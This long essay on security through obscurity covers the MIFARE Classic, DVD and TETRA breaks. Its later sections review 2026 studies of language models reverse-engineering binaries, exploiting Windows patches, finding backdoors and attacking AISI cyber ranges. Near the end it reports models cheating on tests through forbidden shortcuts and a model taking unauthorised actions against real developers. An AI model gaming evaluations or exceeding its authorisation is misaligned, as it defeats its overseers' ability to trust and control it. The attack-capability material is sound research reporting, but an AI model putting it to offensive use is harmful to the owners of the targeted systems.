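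In *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, Nohl, Evans and colleagues describe how they recovered the cipher from the silicon. They dissolved the plastic, polished the chip down layer by layer and photographed each layer through an ordinary optical microscope. The chip has several thousand logic gates, the tiny circuits that perform elementary operations, but only about 70 kinds of them. Once the team had picked out examples of each kind, their software found the rest in under ten minutes. Tracing the wires took longer, and they did it by hand, making many mistakes. To save effort, they reconstructed only the parts that held the cipher and the random number generator. Companies charged so much to reverse-engineer chips that people thought it was beyond most attackers, but the team's software had now removed much of the tedious work.

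Two members of the team, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz, announced the result at a hackers' conference in Berlin in December 2007 but withheld some details. By March, a group at Radboud University Nijmegen had worked out the whole cipher without opening a chip. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) describes how the group built a device for about €40 that could imitate a card, and studied how genuine card readers responded to it. The group also drew on the Berlin announcement and a description of a similar NXP cipher that was already on the internet.

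Secrecy had hidden a weak design. The key was only 48 bits long, so anyone who knew the cipher could try every possible key in 50 minutes with hardware costing about $100,000. The card's "random" numbers were also predictable, since they depended only on how long the card had been switched on. Once the Nijmegen group knew the cipher, it could recover a key from one or two exchanges with a reader in less than a second.

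According to Nohl and colleagues, the designers could have fixed the random numbers without extra hardware and fitted a 64-bit cipher into the same area of the chip. The chip still wouldn't have suited high-security uses, but an outside reviewer in the 1990s could have suggested both changes before NXP made the first billion chips. Nohl (2008) concluded in the slides for a talk that obscurity adds security only in the short run and that the lack of peer review hurts later. For this chip, which cost half as much as the better ones, the short run lasted 14 years, which is fairly long in commercial terms.

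### NXP goes to court

The Nijmegen researchers told the Dutch government about the flaw on 7 March 2008, the day they found it, and told NXP two days later, according to Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008). They had already cloned a working access card and showed that an attacker could copy an employee's card by bumping into its owner with a portable reader. They kept the details to themselves for months and sent NXP their paper in June. In July NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop them from publishing it.

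NXP's argument resembles Schneier's point about skill and ability. In a statement quoted by the legal news site Out-Law, NXP said that an attack took "quite some expertise" even with the algorithm, but would become easy if attack software and equipment reached the public. NXP added that some customers would need years to change their systems.

The judge refused the ban on 18 July. As Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) summarised the ruling, freedom of expression covered publication, and society has to hear about a product's shortcomings before it can act on them. The court also held that the damage to NXP came from making and selling the chip rather than the article, according to The Next Web's *Free public transport in Hong Kong, Britain and The Netherlands* (2008).

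NXP was right, though, that replacing the cards would take years. In March 2008 the researchers knew of no technical countermeasure, because the cipher was built into the hardware of cards already in use. SecureIDNews (2010) reported that London began replacing its cards in 2009 and was still swapping them at ticket offices in April 2010. The Dutch planned a successor with a public algorithm. But Royal Holloway's *Migration Plan Review for the Dutch OV-Chipkaart* (2010) notes that the new card also had to support the old protocol, which left very little choice of chip. The review adds that the changeover would be slow unless somebody detected a major fraud or attack.

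The Netherlands expects to retire the OV-chipkaart at the end of 2027, nearly twenty years after the break. Mobility Payments gives an estimate of €100 million to €150 million for replacing it, but not all of that cost is due to the broken cipher, because the new card is part of a new fare system. Transport operators could wait partly because their central computers record journeys and check for cloned cards, a protection that office doors relying on the card alone didn't have.

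### The DVD scheme

Film studios had faced the same problem with DVD players, which they couldn't recall. The Content Scramble System, which encrypted films on DVDs from 1996, relied on a secret cipher and on keys inside every licensed player. In 1999 programmers extracted a key from a software player and released DeCSS, a program that decrypted the discs. The studios could make new discs that a leaked key wouldn't decrypt. But within weeks the programmer Frank Stevenson published an analysis of the cipher showing that an ordinary computer could work out other keys.

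The film industry also went to court, and in 2000 it won an injunction against the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted the program. By then copies had spread, and a court order could not change the discs and players people already owned. For Blu-ray, the industry adopted a scheme built on AES, a public cipher.

### Police radios

In 2016, Carlo Meijer wrote a master's thesis on breaking a hardened version of the MIFARE Classic, which was still the world's most widely deployed contactless smartcard. A few years later he was working on police radios.

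Most of the world's police forces use Terrestrial Trunked Radio (TETRA), as do many railway, pipeline and electricity companies. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published most of the standard in the 1990s, but showed the encryption algorithms only to approved parties who signed a non-disclosure agreement. It also required manufacturers to protect their radios against reverse engineering. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) was the first thorough outside analysis, published after more than two decades of secrecy.

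The three work for Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, which funded the project with a grant from a non-profit foundation. They began in January 2021 and contacted the Dutch cybersecurity authorities that December, so the core of the work probably took less than a year. They then spent over a year and a half warning manufacturers and users before they went public. They attacked an ordinary Motorola radio, which kept the algorithms encrypted in a protected part of its processor. This protection should have been hard to break, but it failed because of mistakes in how it was built. The radio's software had a flaw, Motorola had left one of the chip's protections unconfigured, and small differences in the processor's timing revealed the decryption key.

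One of the algorithms, TEA1, turned out to be deliberately weak. It reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. An ordinary graphics card tried every 32-bit value in about 52 seconds. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take 2⁴⁸ times as long, or more than 460 million years.

In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, the journalist Kim Zetter asked Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, why the real key length was only 32 bits. He answered that export rules wouldn't have allowed a stronger cipher, and that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue responded to claims like this by running the attack on a laptop from 1998. When Zetter asked why ETSI hadn't at least told customers the real key length, Murgatroyd said that the algorithms were private. TETRA's manufacturers therefore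 knew about a decision that was hidden from the electricity companies, whereas NXP itself didn't know about the mistakes in its secret design.

Another serious flaw affected all the ciphers. TETRA encryption depends on the time, which radios take from a broadcast that anyone can fake. An attacker with a false base station can therefore trick a radio into reusing old encryption and then read what it protected. Meijer and colleagues remark that researchers could have found this flaw from the public documents. Murgatroyd, defending ETSI, overstated a similar point by saying that apart from TEA1 the flaws had nothing to do with the secret algorithms. The weak scheme for hiding users' identities was one of those algorithms, and the team could see a flaw in authentication only after recovering the algorithms.

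Murgatroyd was right about the time broadcast, though, and the case is awkward for both sides. Secrecy didn't hide the flaw, but publication didn't lead anyone to report it either. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the closed parts of TETRA had discouraged researchers from studying any of the system. The equipment was also hard to get, which made suspected flaws difficult to test.

Radio makers could patch the time flaw, although not for every model, and a network stays exposed until its owner has updated or replaced the last vulnerable radio. Nobody can repair TEA1 without making it incompatible with existing equipment. Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* reports that ETSI recommended an extra layer of end-to-end encryption, from one radio to the other. The products that provided this layer were proprietary too, so customers who followed the advice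 may have added another cipher that had not been publicly analysed. In 2025 the same researchers presented the first public analysis of this layer and found a similar weakness in at least one version endorsed by ETSI, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*. The abstract of their talk, Black Hat's *2 Cops 2 Broadcasting* (2025), lists seven vulnerabilities in TETRA and its end-to-end encryption, three of them critical.

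In the interview with Zetter, Murgatroyd called obscurity "also a way of maintaining security" and said that governments had strongly recommended keeping even the replacement algorithms secret. His committee reversed itself a few months later, when ETSI (2023) announced full consensus on publishing all the algorithms, old and new, and said it was open to independent reviews. Alich, Askeland and colleagues (2024) published the first in-depth analysis of TEA3 and described three of the other algorithms as obviously weakened. One of these, TEA7, belongs to the set that ETSI introduced only in 2022.

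### Weapons that outsiders can't buy

Anyone with enough money can buy a travel card or a radio. A missile system is much harder to obtain, and most of its secrecy should come from that difficulty. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how secure such systems are once someone has access.

The GAO reviewed the Defense Department's own security tests from 2012 to 2017. Testers had found critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development, mostly with simple tools and often without being noticed. In one case, two people got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems, though secret, contained commercial or open-source software with unchanged default passwords, which the testers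 looked up on the internet.

Programme officials nevertheless believed their systems were secure, and dismissed some test results as unrealistic. Some officials pointed to the security controls they had installed. The GAO did not find that officials were relying on secrecy, so the review is only indirect evidence about obscurity. It also doesn't measure how hard it would be for an enemy to reach a weapon. But it fits Spafford's warning about brittle protection, because an intruder who did get in would have met little resistance.

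Secrecy also hindered repairs, because classification rules could keep details of an attack on a weapon system from the officials responsible for that system. Even known flaws could go unfixed. According to one test report, a programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. In a 2021 follow-up, the GAO found that the department had improved its testing and its access to experts, but three of the five contracts the GAO examined had contained no cybersecurity requirements when the department awarded them.

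### Breaks that nobody announced

These cases are the ones that became public, and that distorts the picture in two opposite ways.

Some secrets must have come out earlier than the record suggests. After Meijer and colleagues had extracted the TETRA algorithms, they learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had already got TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source. The Bochum group had noticed the same weakness in TEA1 and did not intend to publish it. If academics could keep such a finding private, an intelligence agency certainly could. Murgatroyd told Zetter that he knew of no attacks on TETRA, but somebody who only listens to TEA1 traffic and decrypts it leaves no trace. "More than two decades" is therefore an upper limit on how long the secret lasted, and some governments may have known it from the start.

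However, the record leaves out secret designs that nobody has broken, including those that nobody has tried to attack. Researchers who want a grant or a conference paper choose products that they can buy and that millions of people use. So a handful of famous failures isn't enough to work out what share of secret designs fail. The GAO's review comes closer to a fair sample because it covered almost every system that the military had tested, rather than the ones that made the news.

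The failures also don't prove that secrecy made the designs bad. Public ciphers weaken with age too, as Murgatroyd pointed out, and a fair comparison would need open designs of the same age and budget. TEA2, the TETRA cipher for European emergency services, is a counterexample. It was secret for as long as TEA1, but when Meijer and colleagues read it, they found no serious weakness in the cipher itself.

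Bramah's lock went unpicked for 61 years before someone opened it in 51 hours, and TETRA's algorithms stayed out of public view for over two decades until a small team spent about a year on them. Most of that time passed before anyone is known to have made a serious attempt. Secrecy helped to cause the delay by making an attempt harder and its reward uncertain, and the long delay then looked like evidence of strength. The makers kept selling the same designs, so in one case there were a billion cards to replace by the time somebody looked.

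## Laboratory tests on software without source code

Since the TETRA break, researchers have timed language models on the later part of such work, which is making sense of machine code the analyst already has. Few of the published tests compare the same program with and without its source code, but together they show which parts of the work models can now do on a binary and where they still make mistakes.

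### Working backwards from a patch

The easiest flaw to find in a closed product is one that its maker has just patched. Even so, specialists have usually needed weeks to turn the difference between the old and new binaries into an exploit. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how fast Anthropic's models could do it.

The closed-source half of the study covers 21 flaws in the kernel of Microsoft Windows, the core program that controls everything else on the computer. The flaws date from January and February 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended, so no model could have memorised the answers. All 21 let someone who can already run programs on the computer as an ordinary user take full control of it.

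For each flaw, the model got what an attacker could have had on the day of the patch. This included the old and new binaries, a decompiler's attempt to turn the old binary back into source code, and a list of the functions that had changed. The model also got Microsoft's advisory, which gives the type of flaw, and Microsoft's public debug symbols, which attach the original function names to addresses in the binary. It could test its programs on a live Windows machine and had three attempts at each flaw.

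Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, crashed the machine using 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes and all 18 came within six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200. A crash is only a proof of concept, but for eight of the flaws the model also wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

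Microsoft had told its customers that exploitation was "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview used 13 of those 14 to crash the machine, and wrote a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues think Microsoft bases these ratings on what human researchers can do. If so, the ratings partly measure how tedious a flaw is to exploit, which does little to stop a model.

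The other half of the study used the browser Firefox, whose source code is public. The models got 18 security fixes to the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the language of programs inside web pages. They could see which lines of source code each fix changed, but not the test the programmers had written to check it. The table compares the two halves for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic offered to the public.

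| | Windows (no source code) | Firefox (source code) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flaws tested | 21 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview: crashes | 18 (86%) | 14 (78%) |
| Mythos Preview: time to first crash | 31 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Mythos Preview: working exploits | 8 (38%) | 8 (44%) |
| Opus 4.8: crashes | 15 (71%) | 11 (61%) |
| Opus 4.8: working exploits | 0 | 2 |

Mythos Preview did about as well on Windows as on Firefox. This doesn't show that source code is useless, because the two halves of the test used different flaws in different kinds of software, and only the Windows runs included the maker's advisory. The lack of source code may have hindered weaker models more. Opus 4.8 wrote two exploits for Firefox but none for Windows, although it came close in several attempts. Two other models wrote one Firefox exploit each, and only Mythos Preview wrote a Windows exploit. But the Windows kernel also has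 its own defences, so the lack of source code may not be the reason.

In Anderson's terms, these results are hard to reconcile with a λ of 50, the invented figure for how much harder secrecy made the Cubby's flaws to find before AI. Mythos Preview took only about two and a half times as long to produce its first Windows crash as its first Firefox crash. However, λ describes the search for unknown flaws. A patch greatly narrows the attacker's search, so the true multiplier could be much larger than this comparison suggests.

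The stronger model was also more reliable. In a separate trial with 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on only one. An attacker using an unreliable model can keep trying, but has to pay for the failed attempts.

Several things made the Windows test easier than an attack on an obscure product. Microsoft publishes debug symbols for Windows, which a locker company probably wouldn't do for its lockers. The code was decompiled beforehand, and the timings leave out the two hours or so that this preparation took. For the test, Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards on its public models that would normally hinder an ordinary customer.

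Anthropic was also testing its own product. To guard against false successes, Xiao and colleagues rebuilt each submitted program and ran it on a machine the model had never touched, and a second AI agent checked for cheating. These precautions were sensible, but the company still chose the flaws, the tools and the rules.

The speed matters because updates take time to reach people. Under Microsoft's managed update service, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90 percent of an organisation's devices, and the service forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices received the update.

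### Finding flaws that nobody had fixed

In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) gave models the harder task of finding flaws without a patch to guide them. ("COTS" means commercial off-the-shelf.) The researchers, who work at the University of Illinois rather than at an AI company, built SLYP, an agent with special tools for exploring Windows binaries and running test programs against them. They compared it with two ordinary coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

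The benchmark consists of 20 components of Windows services that accept requests from less privileged programs. The flaws are race conditions, which depend on timing, such as when two requests arrive at almost the same moment and one frees memory that the other is still using. Of the 379 functions that outside programs could call, 64 were vulnerable.

SLYP found all 64 race conditions with either OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. Codex found 61 and Claude Code found 49. An older kind of analysis program, written specifically to detect these race conditions and improved by Lee and colleagues, found at most 35, along with 216 false alarms, compared with two false alarms for SLYP with GPT-5.4.

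The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the list of 64 flaws leaves out any that everybody missed. Lee and colleagues compiled the list from flaws that SLYP, Codex and Claude Code found and flaws that other researchers had reported, and they confirmed each one by hand. They also ran each agent three times and counted its best run on each component. The comparison between the agents is still useful, but nobody knows what share of all the flaws SLYP found.

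In the second part of the test, Lee and colleagues sorted the flaws into 40 cases, told the agents which functions to look at, and asked them to prove the flaws by writing a program that would make the service crash. SLYP succeeded in 27 cases (67.5 percent) with Opus 4.6 and in 23 with GPT-5.4, while Codex and Claude Code succeeded in none.

The ordinary agents scored zero when they had no way to compile a program and run it on the Windows machine. Once Lee and colleagues gave them SLYP's tools, Codex proved 22 cases and Claude Code 26, almost as many as SLYP. A low score on a test like this may therefore reflect poor tools rather than a poor model. The tools took effort to write, about 29,000 lines of code including SLYP, but other agents can use them once they exist.

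The choice of model mattered more for proving vulnerabilities than for finding them. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, found 42 of the 64 vulnerable functions when it ran inside SLYP, but it proved only five of the 40 cases.

SLYP's results outside the benchmark are harder to dismiss. Lee and colleagues used it to find 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows, eight of them in kernel code. That total includes the new flaws found in the benchmark. The team reported all 39 to Microsoft, which paid $203,000 in rewards. Microsoft's engineers have the source code, but their own testing hadn't removed these flaws.

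SLYP's proofs of concept are crashes, though, and Lee and colleagues didn't measure how many an attacker could turn into exploits. They also had Microsoft's debug symbols, as Anthropic did.

### Hidden backdoors

An agent can use a crash to check its own answer. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, tested models on finding backdoors, where there is no such convenient check. A backdoor is a secret way into a program that somebody has deliberately put there. For their benchmark, BinaryAudit, the team from the software company Quesma and the Polish security group Dragon Sector added backdoors to open-source programs that run websites and networks. They compiled the programs, stripped out the names, and asked agents whether each binary contained a backdoor and, if so, where.

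Grabowski and colleagues thought a skilled human could spot the backdoors fairly easily. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the first round, located 49 percent of them, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro located 44 percent. Models also reported backdoors in clean files 28 percent of the time.

In one case, the team had altered a program that assigns addresses to computers on a network, so that it would run any command hidden in a certain kind of message. Opus 4.6 found the right function and noted that it ran commands. But the original program also runs commands for legitimate reasons, and the model wrote that this was probably one of those cases, without checking where the command came from. Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake on another file. It reported a backdoor in ordinary code for reading the program's settings, describing behaviour that didn't exist.

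Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a ranking the company later updated, shows that false alarms aren't inevitable. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex located 46 percent of the backdoors with no false alarms. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro located 49 percent but flagged 17 percent of the clean files.

This difference matters a lot to anyone checking software in bulk. Suppose one program in a thousand has a backdoor (the figure is invented). A model that catches 49 percent of backdoors and flags 17 percent of clean programs would then raise about 350 false alarms for each backdoor it found. The false-alarm rate of zero is also uncertain, because the benchmark has only 33 tasks and only some of them use clean files.

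False alarms are less of a problem for an attacker looking for vulnerabilities than for a defender looking for backdoors, because the attacker can try each suspected flaw on a private copy and discard the ones that don't work. So although BinaryAudit's error rates show that models misread binaries quite often, a misreading doesn't necessarily mean a failed attack.

### Where agents lose the thread

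Zheng, Jana and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, came closest to the ideal comparison, with and without source code. They collected 20 known out-of-bounds errors from ten open-source projects. In this kind of flaw, a program reads or writes past the end of its allotted memory, as the Cubby does when somebody types too many digits.

Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Code the source code and published instructions for reviewing programs, and it found five of the 20 flaws. When they gave it the binaries, analysis tools and instructions they had written for this type of flaw, it again found five. Only two flaws appeared in both sets. Without special instructions, Claude Code found seven flaws from the source code and Codex found five.

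On this small sample, taking away the source code hardly changed the score, mainly because the agents missed most of the flaws either way. The binaries were also easier to read than commercial ones would be, because Zheng and colleagues had switched off compiler optimisation, which rearranges code to make it run faster but also makes it harder to follow.

One of Claude Code's mistakes with the *source* code shows how these searches fail. A program reads a number *n* from a file, reserves 8 × *n* bytes of memory for a list, and then writes *n* entries into the list. The computer stores the product in 64 bits, so 2⁶⁴ wraps round to zero. If *n* is 2⁶¹, then 8 × *n* is 2⁶⁴, and the program reserves no memory before it starts writing. Claude Code found the right lines and noticed that the size of the list and the number of entries both depend on *n*. But it overlooked the factor of 8, concluded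 that the two "wrap identically", and rejected the flaw.

Zheng and colleagues designed a system, also called Veritas, to keep details like this from getting lost. A conventional analysis program first traces the routes by which outside data can reach a risky operation. The model receives only the functions on one route, about five on average, and analyzes them in order while tracking sizes and limits. Other agents then run the binary to test each suspected flaw.

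With this help, Veritas found 18 of the 20 flaws without any source code. Zheng and colleagues checked 957 of the flaws it suspected and found only two false positives. Each suspected flaw cost about $2.09 to generate and test, and an average program produced 188 of them, for a total of roughly $390 per program. They also used Veritas to find a new flaw in macOS, which Apple's customers get only as a binary.

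As with SLYP, much of the difference in results came from the software around the model. A plain agent's score is therefore a poor guide to what a well-organised attacker could do with the same kind of model. But Zheng and colleagues tuned Veritas to one type of flaw, and an attacker would have to adapt it to find other types.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles from security competitions to find where agents get stuck. In each puzzle, the player must recover hidden text from a program. The paper divided the work into eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, solving 62 percent of the puzzles.

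On the harder puzzles, most of the failed runs got through the early, mechanical stages. Successful and failed runs began to differ when the agent had to recognise what calculation the program was doing, which it did in 76 percent of the successful runs and 46 percent of the failed ones. The agent then had to work out what conditions a correct answer must meet, and it did so in 49 percent of the successful runs and 19 percent of the failed ones. Agents that failed tended to reread the same code, while agents that succeeded moved on to writing a program to solve the puzzle.

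Benkraouda and colleagues then tried giving the agents a larger budget, more rounds of planning or an instruction not to give up. Each change turned only 10 to 15 percent of the failures into successes. Of all the successes, 70 percent came within two minutes. If the same is true of commercial software, an attacker can't count on paying for a longer search when the model has failed on a binary.

A better model may understand it, though. On the Firefox patches, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could reproduce two flaws, and Opus 4.8 could reproduce 11. The limit Benkraouda and colleagues found applies to a given model, so an owner shouldn't rely on it for long.

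Tests have produced contradictory results on whether raising a model's reasoning effort helps. In Quesma's ranking, GPT-5.2-Codex found 9 percent of the backdoors at its ordinary setting and 46 percent at its highest. In Benkraouda and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.7 solved fewer puzzles at higher effort settings, while two OpenAI models did worst at the medium setting. A low score at one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the work.

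Some answers also came from memory. Opus 4.7 recited the complete answers to two of the 27 easier puzzles without seeing the files. None of the models could do this on the harder set, but when Benkraouda and colleagues renamed harder puzzles that three models had already solved, success fell by 8 to 30 percentage points. Part of that drop may be chance, because each model had only one attempt at each puzzle and might have failed some of them on a second try even under the original names.

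### Claims with the details withheld

Two months before the patch study, Carlini and colleagues made larger claims about Mythos Preview. They reported that it could reconstruct plausible source code from a binary, search that code for flaws, and check the results against the original binary. They said they had used this method to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that would let an attacker crash servers remotely and others that gave full control of a desktop computer. They also reported flaws in phone firmware that had let them take over smartphones.

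Carlini and colleagues named none of the products, because the makers hadn't fixed the flaws yet. For two of the closed-source findings, they published a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a document. Writing a different document later with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. They promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the maker.

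The April article identifies both closed-source findings only by their hashes. Once the documents are published, outsiders can confirm that the team had them in April. But outsiders can't tell from two documents how many products the team tried or how often the model failed.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) raises the same problem for the April claims in general. A model that finds hundreds of real flaws is far more dangerous than one that mixes them with thousands of false alarms, and nobody outside Anthropic knew the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output. Carlini and colleagues had professional reviewers check 198 reports, and the reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. But the team had already selected these reports as serious, and the article doesn't say how many concerned closed-source products.

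The later tests make the April claims more believable. SLYP found new flaws in Windows with models weaker than Mythos Preview, and Mythos Preview wrote working Windows exploits in June. Neither test provides evidence about phone firmware, and no published test shows Mythos Preview finding a new flaw in a closed-source browser.

Even with the source code, finding a flaw also doesn't guarantee a way to exploit it. Carlini and colleagues scanned the open-source Linux kernel several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model couldn't get past Linux's layers of defence to exploit them. It succeeded only with attacks that started from an existing account on the machine.

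Carlini and colleagues expect defences that rely on friction to weaken and hard barriers to hold. One of their examples of a hard barrier is loading the kernel at a random place in memory, so that an attacker doesn't know where to write. But in their own Linux tests, the model got around this by using a second flaw to learn the addresses, so the barrier depends on the code that keeps those addresses secret.

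Schneier on Security also objects that models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects and major browsers. Industrial controllers, medical devices and custom-built banking software resemble that data much less. If models struggle with them, these systems keep some of the protection of obscurity, even though their owners are the slowest to install fixes.

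Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business Azure, has offered one small example on the other side. In 2026 he gave Claude Opus 4.6 the machine code of a utility he had written for the Apple II home computer in 1986, and reported that it worked out what the program did and found flaws in it. Despite its age, the Apple II isn't obscure, because hobbyists have been documenting the machine and its processor for almost fifty years. No such literature exists on the inside of a particular infusion pump.

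### Networks that the model has to explore

In all of these tests, the model had a copy of the program. Attackers often don't have one, especially when the software runs on somebody else's servers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, that come closer to this situation. The model starts with access to one point in the network and has to discover the rest by sending requests and reading the responses.

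Two of the ranges are The Last Ones, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to break, and Cooling Tower, an industrial control system that takes seven, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten attempts but failed at Cooling Tower, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

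AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. With only ten attempts each time, some of the rise on The Last Ones could be chance.

These results suggest that an unfamiliar network layout gives little protection once an intruder is inside, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar software. AISI's experts build the ranges by arranging machines and vulnerabilities into a chain, so each range has a way through, which a real network might not.

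The ranges also lack security software and active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. They therefore don't test how well an owner could protect a server by noticing and blocking repeated attempts.

AISI also tried several models on a private cloud, a system that lets many users share an organisation's computers. One model found a sequence of five steps that an ordinary user could follow to reach other people's data. AISI reports that the search cost less than £150, and its engineers doubted that a routine review would have found the problem. The problem was a mistake in how people had set up the system rather than a flaw in secret code, but it would have left the owners just as exposed.

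Models sometimes break the rules of these tests, and if the examiners don't notice, the models get credit for work they didn't do. In a separate set of AISI's evaluations, all five models took forbidden shortcuts, from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

In July 2026 AISI ran seven models, including Mythos 5, a later model that Anthropic had restricted, on two ranges. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, but gives no success rates. The success rates on AISI's ranges therefore come from spring 2026 models, and BinaryAudit's come from even older ones. More capable models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

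### The steps outside the laboratory

Xiao and colleagues point out that besides writing an exploit, an attacker has to find a computer that still has the flaw, get the exploit onto it and avoid detection. Their Windows exploits work only for an intruder who can already run programs on the machine. Their Firefox exploits ran against the standalone JavaScript engine, so they show how an attacker might get a foothold in the browser, but not how to take over the whole computer.

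Anyone can get Windows and Firefox, so obtaining the software was not an obstacle in these tests. For other products, obtaining the software can be a large part of the job. A model that reads machine code quickly would have saved the TETRA team only part of its work, because the team first had to get past the protections on the radio's processor.

The laboratory tests also let models fail with little consequence. To prove 23 flaws, SLYP with GPT-5.4 submitted 129 test programs, and most of those that compiled didn't cause a crash. On a private copy of Windows, a failed attempt uses a little computing time, and a successful crash only requires a restart. On a hospital's server, the first unexplained crash might lead an engineer to check the logs.

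## Whether code can be made unreadable to models

Most of the programs in these tests were hard to read only because they were in machine code. An owner who wants more protection can obfuscate the code, using a tool that deliberately makes it harder to read. The tool takes minutes, and undoing its changes used to take a specialist far longer. The owner's engineers are unaffected because they keep the original source code. In Anderson's terms, the owner is trying to increase λ. This makes sense only while obfuscating code is much easier than reversing the obfuscation.

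### What the disguises do

Many tools scramble a program's control flow, the order in which it runs its steps. They cut the program into small pieces and add a central routine that picks which piece runs next, so the layout of the code no longer shows the order. They may also add branches that never run, or replace a simple sum with a long formula that gives the same answer.

A stronger form of obfuscation translates the program into instructions for an invented processor. The program ships with its own virtual machine, software that carries out those instructions. Standard analysis tools can't interpret the instructions because no other program uses them.

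Other disguises mislead the reader with names that suggest the wrong purpose or functions that look important but never run. Programs can also resist inspection by stopping or behaving differently when they detect that someone is monitoring them.

Owners use these methods both to protect secrets they put in the code and to hide mistakes they don't know about, and people often confuse the two purposes. Suppose the Cubby still computes its daily courier code from a secret formula. The makers put the formula there themselves, attackers know that it exists, and every locker has to contain it in some form to use it. The missing length check is a mistake that neither the makers nor the attackers know about. Obfuscation may keep an attacker from noticing it in the code, but if entering forty digits freezes the keypad, it will still do so after the code is obfuscated.

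### Keeping a secret inside a program

Puzzles like the ones Benkraouda and colleagues used are a convenient test of whether code can keep a secret, since an agent either recovers the hidden text or doesn't. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, a paper for the Binary Analysis Research workshop in February 2026, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues gave agents 24 puzzles from 2025 competitions, with up to three attempts at each. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 solved 15 (63 percent), Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 14 (58 percent) and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 19 (79 percent). Between them, the agents solved all but three of the puzzles. Claude Code took between 3 and 35 minutes on each puzzle it solved, while ChatGPT took more than four hours to solve one.

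Taking away the decompiler made little difference. Codex still solved 14 puzzles, and Claude Code solved 17, two more than before. Disguises that work mainly by confusing decompilers are therefore unlikely to stop an agent.

Combined protections worked much better. Five of the puzzles both hid code from inspection and made its structure more complicated. Claude Code, with its decompiler, solved none of those five but 15 of the other 19. ChatGPT solved two of the five and 17 of the other 19. Five puzzles are a small sample, and competition programs are much smaller than commercial ones.

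Nishizaka and colleagues also read the logs of the failures. In one puzzle, several runs analysed a decoy function that never executes and got a wrong answer from it. In another, which used an altered version of a public program, the agents kept assuming that the standard version's rules applied, though human players could compare the program with the published source code. The agents had an advantage when the code concealed a familiar logic puzzle. All three agents solved one that only 2.1 percent of competing teams had solved.

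Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes an April 2026 trial in which researchers disguised the same small password-checking program in various ways with Tigress, an academic obfuscation tool. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the password by reading the code without running it. The model solved 8 of 20 versions (40 percent).

| Disguise | Versions tested | Solved | Cost of each success | Time for each success |
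|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 1 | $0.43 | 2 minutes |
| One technique | 6 | 4 | $0.47 to $6.00 | 2 to 25 minutes |
| Two techniques | 6 | 3 | $1.08 to $3.85 | 6 to 19 minutes |
| Heavier combinations | 7 | 0 | – | – |

The last row shows zero partly because a second copy of the model, which supervised the work, stopped runs that seemed stuck, usually after they had cost a few dollars. Elastic Security Labs thought the model might have succeeded with more money and a little guidance.

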